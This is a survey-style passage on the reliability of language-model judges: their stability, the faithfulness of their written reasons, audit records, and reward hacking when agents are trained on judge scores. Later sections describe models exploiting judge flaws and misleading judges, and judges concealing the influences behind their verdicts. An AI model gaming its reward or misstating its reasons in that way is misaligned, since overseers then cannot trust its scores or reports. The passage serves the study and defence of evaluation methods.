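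### Changing the words of a rubric

A judge's verdict can also depend on how a rubric is worded. In *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026), researchers gave GPT-4o-mini the same rubric in its original form, with the criteria in reverse order, and in different words. Scores tended to shift more with methods that relied directly on the rubric's text than with methods that first turned the rubric into a fixed scoring specification and later adjusted the scores. This difference was smaller for short, simple rubrics.

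*JudgeSense* (2026) measures the share of a judge's verdicts that stay the same after rewording, and notes that some changes are ordinary noise. If a judge changes 5% of its verdicts on identical input and 12% after rewording, the rewording accounts for only about seven percentage points.

A judge can also be too stable, keeping its verdict when the criteria change. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of criteria for medical conversations and left the replies unchanged. A judge that follows the criteria should reverse its verdict every time, but verdicts reversed in only 16.8% of cases for one model's replies and 32.2% for another's. A small language model wrote the reversed criteria, so some may be faulty, but that is unlikely to explain so many unchanged verdicts.

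A clearer rubric does not necessarily make verdicts more accurate. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), clarifying rubrics without using human labels made judges agree more with each other but no more with people.

### A short test routine

A developer can start with about 100 trajectories that people have labelled, including several attempts at each task and some borderline cases. The repetition test should come first, because it shows how much change to expect from noise alone. Ayyagari recommends at least five runs.

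*BabelJudge* (2026) adds a test for pairwise judges that is designed for trajectories. The developer copies a good trajectory, adds redundant steps to the end of the copy, and checks whether the judge prefers the longer version when the two are shown in either order.

| Bad result | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts change on identical input | Random sampling or borderline cases | Lower the temperature, take a vote, or send close cases to a person |
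| Swapping the order changes more verdicts than repetition does | A preference for one position | Judge both orders and combine the probabilities |
| Scores tie, but comparisons pick a winner | A coarse scale | Use a finer scale and expected values |
| Scores clearly favour one attempt, but comparisons favour the other | Different criteria in the two formats | Use the same written criteria for both |
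| Cycles remain after combining both orders | Criteria that change between pairs | Write the criteria once for each task |
| Rewording an item changes verdicts more than repetition does | An ambiguous item | Rewrite it and check it against human labels |
| Reversing an item's meaning leaves the verdict unchanged | The judge is ignoring the item | Judge the item in a separate call, or change the model |
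| The judge prefers a trajectory with redundant steps | A preference for length | Remove repeated steps before judging |
| Verdicts are stable but disagree with human labels | Missing evidence, wrong criteria or a weak model | Fix the input or the rubric, or change the model, since voting will not help |

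## Whether the written reasons can be trusted and checked

A stable judge gives the same verdict every time, but a person who relies on that verdict may also want to know what it is based on. Developers often call reasoning judges interpretable because people can follow their written reasons. But it may be unclear whether those reasons produced the verdict (faithfulness) and whether anyone can check them against the trajectory (auditability).

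A justification can be unfaithful and still checkable. Suppose the record of the train-ticket attempt names the model behind the agent, and the judge tends to mark that model down. The judge fails the attempt because of the model's name but writes that the fare was non-refundable. A reviewer can confirm this on the fare page, and it is enough to justify the verdict. Another judge might write that the agent "seemed careless". That may be its real reason, but it doesn't tell the reviewer which step to check.

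Checking the fare page settles this one case, but it doesn't reveal that the judge will also fail the same agent when it buys the right ticket. To find influences like that, a developer has to change the input and see whether the verdict changes.

### Influences that judges leave out

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, attached irrelevant labels to pairs of replies and asked six judges to pick the better one. In one test, the labels dated one reply to 2025 and the other to 1950. The researchers then swapped the labels without changing the replies. They measured how much more often each judge chose a reply when it had the newer date, and how often the judge's explanation mentioned the date.

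They used 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of creative texts. The shifts below are in percentage points:

| Judge | Factual answers: shift | Factual answers: date mentioned | Creative texts: shift | Creative texts: date mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 | 0% | 16 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13 | 0% | 9 | 1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 37 | 0% | 14 | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37 | 46% | 31 | 0% |
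| Qwen3 235B | 32 | 57% | 29 | 5% |

The largest shift was 71 points, for Claude 3 Haiku on creative texts, and its explanations never mentioned the date. Gemma and Qwen often mentioned the date on factual questions, but their verdicts shifted about as much as those of the judges that did not mention it. Labels that named a human or a language model as the author had smaller effects, and almost no explanation mentioned them. *The Silent Judge* (2025) found the same pattern earlier.

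A date can be a fair reason to prefer one factual answer, since an answer from 1950 may be out of date, but a faithful judge would then give that reason. The output format in this experiment put the chosen reply before the explanation, so the judges probably explained choices they had already made. A judge that writes its reasons first might do better. All six models are also now old.

### The experiment in *Faithful or Fabricated*

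Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated*, looked at changes in the explanation as well as the verdict. They kept the texts fixed and changed only a cue that should not matter, such as a label. If the cue has no influence, two equations hold:

P(verdict | texts, cue) = P(verdict | texts)

E[φ(explanation) | texts, cue] = E[φ(explanation) | texts]

Here φ is any measurable property of the explanation, such as how closely its wording matches a label. A judge can satisfy both equations and still invent its reasons, so the researchers treat meeting the equations as necessary for reliable explanations, but not as proof that the explanations are faithful.

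The judges compared two summaries of the same document under five conditions:

| Condition | What the judge sees |
|---|---|
| Blind | The two summaries without labels |
| True | Summary 1 labelled as the work of a language model, summary 2 as the work of an older extraction program |
| Flipped | The same two labels, swapped |
| Placebo | Labels that look credible but carry no information |
| Reveal after | The flipped labels, then the true ones once the judge has given a verdict |

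In most of the experiments, one language model had written both summaries, giving the same content in different words, so one label was false even in the "true" condition. Two people compared the summaries for 100 of the documents. One called 94 of the pairs ties and the other called 92 ties, so a good judge should also call most of them ties, whatever the labels.

When the judges gave a verdict followed by a short explanation, they never called a tie. This table shows how often each one chose summary 1 in 1,000 comparisons:

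| Judge | Blind | True | Flipped | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 54% | 100% | 80% | 96% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47% | 86% | 76% | 68% |
| Mistral 7B | 55% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 46% | 75% | 75% | 23% |
| Zephyr 7B | 51% | 100% | 100% | 92% |

Adding labels clearly changed the verdicts, but it is less clear that the judges followed what the labels said, because they still preferred summary 1 after the labels were flipped. The paper's main text reports almost no movement towards the flipped labels, while its appendix describes the same result as strong anchoring to them. The flipped condition is therefore weak evidence for either reading.

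After the researchers revealed the true labels, the judges reversed between 76% and 85% of their verdicts. The labels alone can't explain all of these reversals, because Mistral chose summary 1 every time with either set of labels but still reversed 76% of its verdicts. It may have changed its answers because the correction itself implied that the first ones were wrong.

The explanations changed even when the verdict did not. Tapwal and colleagues report an average distance of 0.75 to 0.81 between the explanations with and without labels, on a scale where 0 means identical. This figure is hard to accept as an average. They define the distance as:

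distance = (1 − cosine similarity) / 2

A distance of 0.78 requires a cosine similarity of −0.56, which would be very unusual for two explanations of the same choice. The paper also defines a second measure, the share of explanations that changed by more than some threshold, and 0.78 may be that share instead. Either way, the figure includes harmless rewording. A narrower measure is the share of explanations whose wording was closer to the description of the favoured label than to that of the other label. With the verdict unchanged, this share was about 43% for Mistral, 25–35% for Llama and at most 10% for the other three.

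The paper shows that cues can change a judge's verdict and can change its explanation. It does not report how often the two changed together, so it does not show how often a judge changed its verdict and then wrote new reasons to fit.

### Recording the evidence before the verdict

Tapwal and colleagues also tested two procedures meant to reduce these effects. In one, the prompt told the judge to evaluate accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. In the other, called Proof-Before-Preference, the judge first wrote notes on each criterion and quoted supporting passages. The software then locked the notes, and the judge had to base its scores and verdict on them alone.

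Criteria without locked evidence did little to keep labels from influencing verdicts. Judges using them called 71–84% of pairs ties when blind, but only 8–22% once they saw the true labels. With locked evidence, judges called 82–94% of pairs ties with or without labels, and reversed only 5–22% of their verdicts after seeing the labels.

The criteria even made the judge favour padded summaries more. Adding redundant text to one summary raised the share of verdicts in its favour by 4–11 percentage points with the direct procedure, 9–14 points with criteria and at most 2 points with locked evidence. A criterion such as completeness may give the judge an acceptable-sounding reason to favour a summary that is merely longer.

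These results are promising for a simple change to the prompts, but the tests used small models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the results are reported without confidence intervals. Most of the pairs were near-ties, so a judge could do well by declining to choose. The label tests don't show whether locked evidence helps a judge find the better candidate when there is one.

### Testing a judge of agents for hidden influences

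A developer can run similar tests on trajectories, for example by changing only the name of the agent's model throughout the record. If more verdicts change than when the judge rereads the original record, the name influences the verdicts. The developer can then check whether any justification mentions the name.

Another test is to change the fact cited in the justification. Suppose a developer has 100 failed attempts whose only fault was that the ticket was non-refundable, and the judge gave that reason each time. The developer edits every page and message in the record so that the fare is refundable, then runs the judge again. If it now passes 95 of them, the fare type was important to its verdicts. If it still fails 40, something else also affected its verdicts, and the stated reason was at best incomplete. Each attempt must have only one fault, because a second would justify failing the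 edited version.

These tests don't depend on the judge writing down everything that affects its verdict, which is useful because models may now do more of their work out of sight. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models before release, reports that these models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. The institute studies the oversight of agents, but a judge built on such a model could also reach a verdict without writing down how.

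### Right verdicts for reasons that people share

A less direct check is to compare a judge's reasons with those of human experts. Wang and colleagues did this in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* with 1,000 pairs of replies. They broke each expert explanation into separate points, about four per pair, and asked the judge for five reasons. Another model then scored how well each of the judge's reasons matched an expert's point, from 0 to 1. Each reason could match only one point, so a single broad remark could not earn credit several times. The measure is:

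rationale consistency = average of (total match score / number of expert points)

On the advertisements with a 100-character limit, o3 matched three of the experts' four points and scored 0.75, while o3-mini matched none and scored 0. Over the whole set, o3-mini's consistency was almost 50% lower than o3's, although their verdicts were similarly accurate. The best of the 19 models reached a consistency of only about 0.4.

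A low score does not prove that the reasons were false. The measure also doesn't test faithfulness, since a judge could learn to write what experts would write and still decide for other reasons.

In *R-Align*, Lai and colleagues only required a justification to include the main reason in a reference explanation. Their results on one set of chatbot replies show how little accuracy reveals about the reasons:

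| Judge | Correct verdicts | Share of these that missed the main reason |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, without extended reasoning | 77.5% | 20.5% |
| GPT-5, with extended reasoning | 76.0% | 11.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, without | 78.4% | 15.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with | 79.9% | 12.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, without | 75.9% | 24.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with | 77.5% | 29.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 76.5% | 37.9% |

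All the judges were right about equally often, but GPT-OSS-120B missed the main reason three times as often as GPT-5 with extended reasoning. The researchers conclude that extended reasoning makes justifications sounder, but DeepSeek-V3.2 did worse with it on all three of their datasets.

The strongest judges look much better here than in the study by Wang and colleagues. Much of the difference is probably because finding the main reason is easier than finding everything an expert noticed. Gemini 3 Pro's reference explanations may also be closer to other models' reasoning than to people's.

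### What a reviewer can check in each format

How well a reviewer can check a doubtful judgment depends on its form. If it is a single score, the reviewer can only compare it with the scores of similar attempts, or edit the agent's trajectory and see whether the score changes. Both require more runs or more data.

A reviewer can compare each verdict on a checklist with the record. In their survey of rubrics, Chen and colleagues include this in the definition of a rubric, whose criteria should be separate units that evaluators can verify independently. Unlike a free-form justification, a checklist produces the final result from the item verdicts by a fixed formula, so a reviewer can recalculate it and see which item decided the case. The reviewer still does not know what led the judge to each verdict.

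However, checking the verdict on each checklist item does not reveal a missing item, such as one that would catch the purchase of a second ticket. To find gaps like this, the reviewer has to compare the checklist with the user's request, and then with what the agent did.

A justification can mention the second ticket without anyone having foreseen it. Whether a reviewer can check the text depends on how specific its claims are. Wang and colleagues distinguish reasons that cite concrete evidence, reasons that name a fault without locating it, and generic remarks. For the ticket attempt, these might look as follows:

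| Claim | What the reviewer can do |
|---|---|
| "At step 13, the agent paid for a fare marked non-refundable" | Open step 13 and look |
| "The agent ignored one of the user's conditions" | Search the whole trajectory for a condition that might fit |
| "The attempt was less careful than it should have been" | Nothing definite |

A judge may also omit an important step from a favourable justification, and a reviewer who only confirms the justification's claims will not check that step. Such gaps are easier to see if the judge has to list every condition and the evidence for it. The result is a checklist with reasons attached, which is probably the easiest form to audit.

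### An audit record for the ticket attempt

To make later checks possible, the software has to save the user's exact instruction and an unaltered copy of the trajectory along with the verdict. It also has to save the version of the rubric, including its items and the rule that combines them, and the exact version of the judge, including its prompt and settings. Without the versions, nobody can tell whether two verdicts differ because the attempts differ or because someone changed the judge.

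For each item, the record holds the verdict, the step that supports it, and a quotation from that step. Suppose a judge wrongly passed the ticket attempt. An invented record might contain:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Instruction | Book a refundable train ticket for under 80 euros and email me the receipt |
| Trajectory | Run 2207, 17 steps |
| Rubric | Train booking, version 3; every item must hold |
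| Judge | Model version, prompt version 5, temperature 0 |
| Verdict | Pass |

| Item | Verdict | Step | Quoted evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent bought a ticket for the requested journey | yes | 14 | "Booking confirmed: Vienna to Graz, 12 May" |
| The ticket cost less than 80 euros | yes | 13 | "Total: 74.00 EUR" |
| The ticket is refundable | yes | 9 | "Flex tickets can be refunded until departure" |
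| The agent emailed the receipt | yes | 16 | "Message sent. Attachment: receipt.pdf" |

The audit can begin with software that looks up each quotation at the stated step. All four quotations are genuine, so the judge has not invented any evidence. The software also applies the rule to the four verdicts and confirms that they give a pass. If the trajectory consists of screenshots, the record must include the position of the quoted text in the image, or the software must be able to read text in images.

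A reviewer then checks whether each quotation supports its item. The quotation from step 9 describes Flex tickets but doesn't show that the agent bought one. The reviewer opens step 13, where the agent paid, and finds the words "Saver fare, non-refundable". The reviewer changes the third verdict to no, so the attempt fails under the rule.

The error is visible here because the evidence for the price and the evidence for the refund terms come from different steps. It would be hard to catch in a fluent paragraph, since the sentence about refunds is a real quotation. A developer could add a rule to the next version of the rubric that evidence about the ticket must come from the payment page or the confirmation.

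The reviewer should also check whether a later step reversed an action cited as evidence. For example, the agent might have chosen a refundable fare at step 10 and switched to a cheaper, nonrefundable one at step 12. Software can also list every payment, deletion and outgoing message in the trajectory, so that the reviewer can check whether the user requested each one. This list would reveal actions the checklist doesn't cover, such as buying a second ticket, and is much shorter than the full record.

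The record does not make the judge faithful, because the judge may decide first and look for quotations afterwards, as it could have done with the line about Flex tickets. The software can make this harder by saving the quotations before it asks for any verdict, as Tapwal and colleagues do. A poor choice of evidence would still lead to a wrong verdict, but the reviewer could see that the evidence was the problem.

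### Asking a second model to check the reasons

People have time to audit only a small share of the records, so a developer may want another model to do it. How well this works depends heavily on the question the model is asked. Arunkumar (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, studied explanations of decisions that follow exact rules, such as who may receive public housing. In one case, a family had assets above the limit and also owned a suitable home, either of which was enough to exclude them. A model correctly gave the assets as a reason for the refusal but left out the home, so a family that reduced its assets and reapplied would be refused again because of the home.

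Because the rules were exact, Arunkumar could calculate whether changing the cited facts could reverse a decision. Changing them can reverse a refusal only if they include at least one fact from every independent reason for it. If two reasons have no fact in common, an explanation that names only one of them always fails this test.

Arunkumar then showed 2,800 explanations to each of three judges. They rated from 1 to 5 whether the reasons were correct, and separately whether changing the cited facts would reverse the decision. The table uses AUROC, another name for AUC, to show how well each rating separated explanations that passed the exact test from those that failed it (0.5 is guessing):

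| Judge | Explanations rated 4 or 5 for correct reasons | AUROC, "Are the reasons correct?" | AUROC, "Would acting on them work?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 84% | 0.62 | 0.97 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 87% | 0.57 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 89% | 0.56 | 0.67 |

The first question's poor results are partly understandable, since a true but incomplete reason is still correct. But the ratings were also barely better than guessing at identifying explanations that named a rule that had really applied (AUROC 0.54 to 0.56), and the judges passed most of the explanations they read. The second question worked very well for two judges and poorly for the third, so a developer has to test the checker too.

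The same problem can arise with agents. Suppose the ticket agent bought a non-refundable fare and also sent the receipt to the wrong address. A judge fails the attempt and mentions only the fare. A second model checking whether that reason is correct will approve it. The developer fixes the fare selection, and the next attempt fails because of the address. It would be better to ask the second model whether the attempt would have passed without the faults listed in the justification.

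Asking the first judge to list all the faults also helps. In Arunkumar's tests, 14 open models gave explanations that passed the exact test less than 90% of the time. Telling these models to name every rule behind the refusal raised their pass rates by 14 to 61 percentage points. A checklist judge lists faults by default, but only those its items cover.

A second model does better at checking a judge's reasons when someone has already supplied the right reasons to compare them with, because the task is easier. Wang and colleagues found that two very different models gave almost the same average scores when they matched judges' reasons to the experts' points (R² = 0.983). Lai and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-120B agreed fairly closely with Gemini 3 Pro on whether a justification covered the reference reason, with F1 scores of 84 to 91 out of 100. Both results show agreement between models,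 which can share mistakes.

A new trajectory has no expert explanation to compare with the judge's. The audit record partly makes up for this because it lets the developer ask a second model narrow questions, such as "Does the quotation from step 9 describe the ticket that the agent bought at step 13?" The second model should see both steps and the user's instruction. It should probably not see the first judge's verdict, which could influence it much as the labels did in the experiments with summaries. Each question should also go in a separate call, because one question can affect the answer to the next. When Arunkumar asked GPT-6 Luna to rate overall quality alone, instead of right after the question about acting on the explanation, the AUROC of the quality rating fell from 0.94 to 0.89.

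### Whether justifications help human reviewers

A justification can help a reviewer find the decisive step quickly, or it can persuade the reviewer to accept a wrong verdict. The experiments described here can't show which effect is larger for human reviewers, because they test language models. The simulated readers in Arunkumar's study are also language models.

A developer can measure the effect on the people who will do the work. Reviewers receive attempts with known outcomes, including some that the judge got wrong. One group sees only the verdict and the trajectory, and another also sees the justification. The developer should count correct and wrong verdicts separately, because an average can hide over-trust. In this invented example, the judge is right 85% of the time:

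| | Verdict only | Verdict and justification |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers accept a correct verdict | 90% | 98% |
| Reviewers reject a wrong verdict | 60% | 40% |
| Reviewers make the right decision overall | 85.5% | 89.3% |
| Wrong verdicts accepted per 1,000 attempts | 60 | 90 |

Reviewers who see the justifications are more accurate overall, but they miss 50% more of the judge's errors. If their job is to stop wrong payments, the justifications would do more harm than good. A third group could see the audit record instead of a paragraph. This would show whether step references and quotations help reviewers catch errors or only make the verdict look better supported.

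## What happens when agents are trained on the judgments

Training an agent on a judge's verdicts influences which attempts the judge will score next. The agent learns to produce more of whatever the judge rewards, including failed attempts that the judge wrongly accepts. The judge's scores can therefore keep rising while the agent's work gets worse.

### Why a good test result is not enough

In an invented example, a judge of train-ticket tasks is right on 98% of 1,000 test attempts. In ten of its 20 errors, the judge accepts an attempt in which the agent's last message calls a non-refundable fare refundable. Such attempts are only 1% of the test, so they hardly affect the judge's accuracy. But training on the judge's verdicts rewards each one as a success. If they grow to 40% of the agent's attempts, the judge's accuracy falls below 60%, even though the judge has not changed.

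Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023). They treated a large model's scores as the true scores and trained scalar reward models on its labels. As training pushed up the reward models' scores, the true score rose and then fell.

Which mistakes a model learns to exploit depends on the model as well as the judge. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, calculated how many rewards each known flaw in a judge would bring per training step:

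exposure = responses per step × P(model produces the pattern) × P(judge accepts it)

Researchers trained a small model on mathematics problems against seven judges. The model exploited a flaw in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first flaw it exploited was the one with the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the one the judge accepted most often in only six. A judge's accuracy on a fixed test did not help predict whether the model would exploit it. On hard problems, a judge with 97.9% accuracy was exploitable in all three runs, while one with 93.3% was exploitable in only one.

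The researchers added the flawed patterns to the model's earlier training because it otherwise produced them too rarely. Their results therefore show which flaw a model is likely to find first, but not how often this happens in ordinary training.

Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. GRPO, the method used to train WebArbiter, rewards a response according to how much better it scores than the others in its group. If the judge accepts only one of eight responses, that response gets an advantage of about 2.5. If it accepts six, each gets about 0.5. On a task the agent rarely solves, a wrongly accepted response may be the only one rewarded in its group, so it has a large effect on training.

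### Training models with and without a reasoning judge

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reasoning makes a judge safer to train against. The tasks were chat instructions, so we can only infer how the results apply to agents.

A large open model, gpt-oss-120b, served as the reference and scored replies from 0 to 9. Smaller Qwen3 models learned to judge from about 164,000 of these examples. Some learned to give a score immediately. Others first learned to imitate the reference's reasoning, then went through reinforcement learning that rewarded scores more the closer they were to the reference's. Each judge then supplied the reward for training small chat models, and the reference scored the chat models' replies to 1,000 new instructions.

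The table shows how well some of the judges agreed with the reference before this training (100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), and how the reference rated the resulting chat models:

| Judge | Agreement | Reference's ratings of the trained models |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, immediate score | 87.8 | Rose, then fell sharply |
| The same, with rubrics | 89.7 | Rose, then fell sharply |
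| 8 billion, reasoning (about 982 tokens) | 89.3 | High |
| 4 billion, reasoning | 85.9 | High |
| 8 billion, reasoning (about 200 tokens) | 86.0 | Better than with 43 tokens, but lower on average than with 982 |
| 8 billion, reasoning (about 43 tokens) | 79.9 | More severe reward hacking than with 200 tokens |
| 8 billion, reasoning learned without imitation | 86.0 | Reward hacking, as with immediate scores |

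Judges that scored immediately led to reward hacking at every size from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Larger judges only delayed it and allowed a higher peak first. Neither a penalty for drifting from the original chat model nor rubrics that the reference wrote for each instruction prevented it, although the rubrics raised the 14-billion-parameter judge's agreement from 87.8 to 89.7.

Agreement on the fixed test predicted these results poorly. The judge with rubrics had the highest agreement in the table but still led to reward hacking. Three reasoning judges each had agreement of about 86, but the models trained with them received widely different ratings. Even with a reasoning judge, one with 1.7 billion parameters, the trained models still got worse, though less severely.

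Pairwise judges showed the same difference between reasoning and immediate verdicts. Training with them took about six times as long, because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of replies in a group.

Liu and colleagues read the outputs of the models trained with reasoning judges and found that the high ratings came from text that misled the judges, including the reference judge. One of these models, trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, also scored 89.6% on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark, with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

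The experiment therefore does not show that reasoning judges train better models. The smaller judges may have developed weaknesses similar to the reference's by imitating its reasoning, so whatever misled them also misled the reference. This would explain why judges trained without imitation did not lead to the same high ratings, though the study did not test this explanation directly.

A second model's approval is weak evidence of an agent's quality, even when that model is larger and wasn't used to reward the agent. If the second model's ratings fall while the training score rises, something has probably gone wrong. If both rise, the agent may have improved, or it may have learned to mislead both judges.

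### Training an agent with scores and critiques

Fan and colleagues used a reasoning judge to train Reagent, an agent with 8 billion parameters that can search the web, run code and read files. For each trajectory, the judge returns three things: its reasoning about the attempt, a short critique of the agent's mistakes, and a score from 0 to 1. The researchers tried three ways of using them:

- **Reagent-C** uses the critique without any training. The agent makes an attempt, reads the critique and tries again.
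- **Reagent-R** uses the score in training. The reward is 1 for a correct final answer, plus 0.3 times the judge's score.
- **Reagent-U** uses both in training. The agent makes a first attempt and a second one after reading the critique, and learns from the rewards for both. In use, it works without critiques.

The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly on four benchmarks. GAIA has questions for general assistants, of which only those without images or other media are used here. Humanity's Last Exam has difficult academic questions, and the other two benchmarks test web search and navigation.

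| Agent | GAIA | WebWalkerQA | Humanity's Last Exam | xbench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 21.4 | 29.0 | 4.0 | 9.0 |
| Reagent-C | 25.2 | 35.5 | 4.6 | 15.0 |
| Trained without the judge | 34.0 | 43.5 | 6.8 | 32.0 |
| Reagent-R | 36.9 | 45.3 | 10.0 | 41.0 |
| Reagent-U | 43.7 | 46.2 | 10.8 | 43.0 |

Both kinds of feedback helped. These gains are more convincing than high ratings alone because the evaluation compared the agent's final answers with known correct ones. The GAIA percentages are based on 103 questions, so Reagent-U's lead over Reagent-R there is only seven questions. Reagent-U also trains on a second attempt at each question, so the critiques may not explain all of its advantage.

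Known answers also limited how much harm the judge could do during training. The judge could never make a wrong answer more rewarding than a correct one, because a wrong answer earned at most 0.3 and a correct one at least 1. But when every attempt in a group was wrong, only the judge's scores separated them, so GRPO would still reinforce the highest-scoring attempt.

On two benchmarks, the researchers also varied the weight given to the judge. Performance levelled off at weights between 0.2 and 0.4 and fell slightly at 0.5. The researchers did not train an agent on the judge's score alone, so Reagent does not show what would happen on tasks without known answers.

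### Checklist rewards for agents

Checklists can supply a reward when there is no single correct answer. In *CM2*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to use software tools while talking to a user. GPT-5 turned existing conversations into checklists, with evidence, a pass condition and a weight for each item. One small open model both judged the items and simulated the tools.

The agent's score rose from 18.6% to 26.8% on τ²-Bench, a successor to τ-bench, and from 56.2 to 68.2 on ToolSandbox, another test of tool use. When the agent was instead trained to imitate the conversations in the same data, it scored 18.4% and 55.3. These scores did not come from the checklist judge, so they are better evidence of improvement than a rising reward.

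Zhang and colleagues also compared rewarding each step, each turn of the conversation and the whole trajectory. Step rewards gave the fastest early progress, but training then collapsed sooner and more severely. Training with whole-trajectory rewards was slower but more stable. They think that frequent rewards amplify random errors by the judge and the simulated tools, so they kept detailed checklist items but combined them into one reward per trajectory.

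Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ARCO*, compared several kinds of reward for agents that answer questions by searching. Their own judge writes three criteria for each step, scores the step against them, and keeps learning as the agent changes. The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers for agents built on Qwen3-4B:

| Reward | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
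| Correct final answer only (best of two methods) | 41.0 | 63.4 | 26.0 |
| Rubric for the whole attempt, unchanging judge (best of three) | 38.0 | 61.4 | 26.6 |
| Scalar score for each step | 38.6 | 62.0 | 25.8 |
| ARCO | 42.8 | 65.2 | 27.4 |

Neither the rubric judges nor the scalar judge had a clear advantage over checking the final answer. ARCO did best, and removing its written criteria lowered accuracy on the first two benchmarks by about three points, or only 15 of the 500 questions in each. ARCO's judge also depends on known answers, because its training makes the step scores add up to the actual result. A developer who can check the answer should therefore keep that check in the reward and use the judge to add detail.

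### How models exploit checklist rewards

An agent can satisfy a checklist item without doing what the item's author intended. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) gives the example of an agent that calls a search tool but guesses the answer from what it already knows. An item that checks only whether the agent searched would reward this behavior.

Most of the detailed evidence comes from medical and scientific questions. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) looked at the rubric items that a model newly passed during training and measured the share of these passes that three stronger judges unanimously rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28% across the two fields.

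Both training judges made similar mistakes. They accepted answers that met only part of an item, gave credit for things the answer only implied, or accepted a related point instead of the required one. A newer judge can have the same problem. *MetaRubric* (2026) found that training scores rose while scores from stronger judges fell, whether the training judge was GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5.4-mini. The training judges sometimes gave credit for information that was completely absent.

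A stronger judge cannot make up for an incomplete checklist. In the medical experiment with GPT-OSS-120B, the three stronger judges preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they used the checklist, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they did not. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, relevant and concise.

Mahmoud and colleagues found that 90.2% of the rubric weight rewarded answers for including something, and only 8.6% concerned errors or unwanted content. This may explain the result, but they did not test whether changing the balance would prevent it. An agent trained mainly on a list of things to do might likewise learn to take unnecessary actions.

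The formula that combines checklist items can make a trained model's answers worse. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on medical checklists, using a weighted sum to combine the items. The model's score on checklists like those used in training rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria written by physicians fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Shortening the answers by 42% did not restore the lost points.

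The researchers also found a warning sign before any training, when they edited the original model's answers and measured how the reward changed. Removing the key recommendation lowered the reward by only 0.9 points, while naming an extra item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3. Rewording an answer without changing its meaning changed the reward by about one point. To look for similar signs when judging agents, a developer can use the tests described earlier, which change a decisive fact in a trajectory or add redundant steps.

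### Making checklist rewards harder to exploit

One remedy is to group items and give credit only if every item in the group is met. In the train-ticket example, the non-refundable ticket meets three of four items and scores 0.75 with equal weights. If the journey, price and refund terms instead form one group with weight 3, and the emailed receipt has weight 1, the same attempt scores 1/4 = 0.25, because failing the refund item also removes the credit for the journey and price.

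Grouping the medical criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost score. The full method in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also gives each group a condition that fails the whole group, such as delaying urgent care. The model trained with this method scored 36.8 on the physicians' criteria, compared with 26.0 for the weighted sum, but still well below the original model's 54.1. Like must-pass items, grouping also makes the judge's false fails more harmful.

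Another remedy is to omit some checklist items at random. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) left out about 30% or 50% of the items at each training step, scoring every answer to a question on the same remaining items. This makes it harder for a model to rely on one easy item. In science, a stronger judge's ratings of an 8-billion-parameter model still fell by 16.4 to 18.0 points from their peak with this method, compared with 21.5 points without it.

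A developer can also revise the checklist as the agent changes. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained a research agent this way in *DR Tulu*. At each step, a model compared several of the agent's reports and wrote new items, including some that penalized reward hacking, such as copying retrieved text word for word to improve the citation score. The software removed items that gave every report the same score, since they did not help distinguish good reports from bad ones.

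The agent's average score on four research benchmarks rose from 53.9 to 65.6 during reinforcement learning. Model judges applied rubrics that people had written or checked, so the scores could still include some of the judges' mistakes. The method may suit long reports better than short answers. When Tian and colleagues tried it on HotpotQA, the agent answered 32.2% of questions correctly, compared with 34.4% for the original model.

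Developers can fix some faults before training begins, as *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) tested rubrics from eleven automatic generators against fixed limits on what the evidence supported. Depending on the generator, 8–26% of the rubrics rewarded an answer that broke those limits over an honest one. Rubrics written to respect the limits did not reward the answer that broke them in any of 45 cases.

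A developer cannot tell from the training score whether a remedy worked. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) therefore used two judges that never saw the training rubric. They compared each answer with a reference answer, which makes them harder to mislead. But the paper goes too far in treating their ratings as something reward hacking could not produce, since Liu and colleagues found outputs that misled judges not used in training.

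People therefore need to check samples throughout training, using criteria that aren't part of the reward. In one medical run by Yang and colleagues, the stronger judge's ratings peaked around step 240, while the training judge's score was still rising at step 600. Anyone who checked only at the end would have missed the better version. The sample should include random attempts and some of the highest-scoring ones, which are likely to include attempts that the judge overrates.

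## Choosing a format and testing it before use

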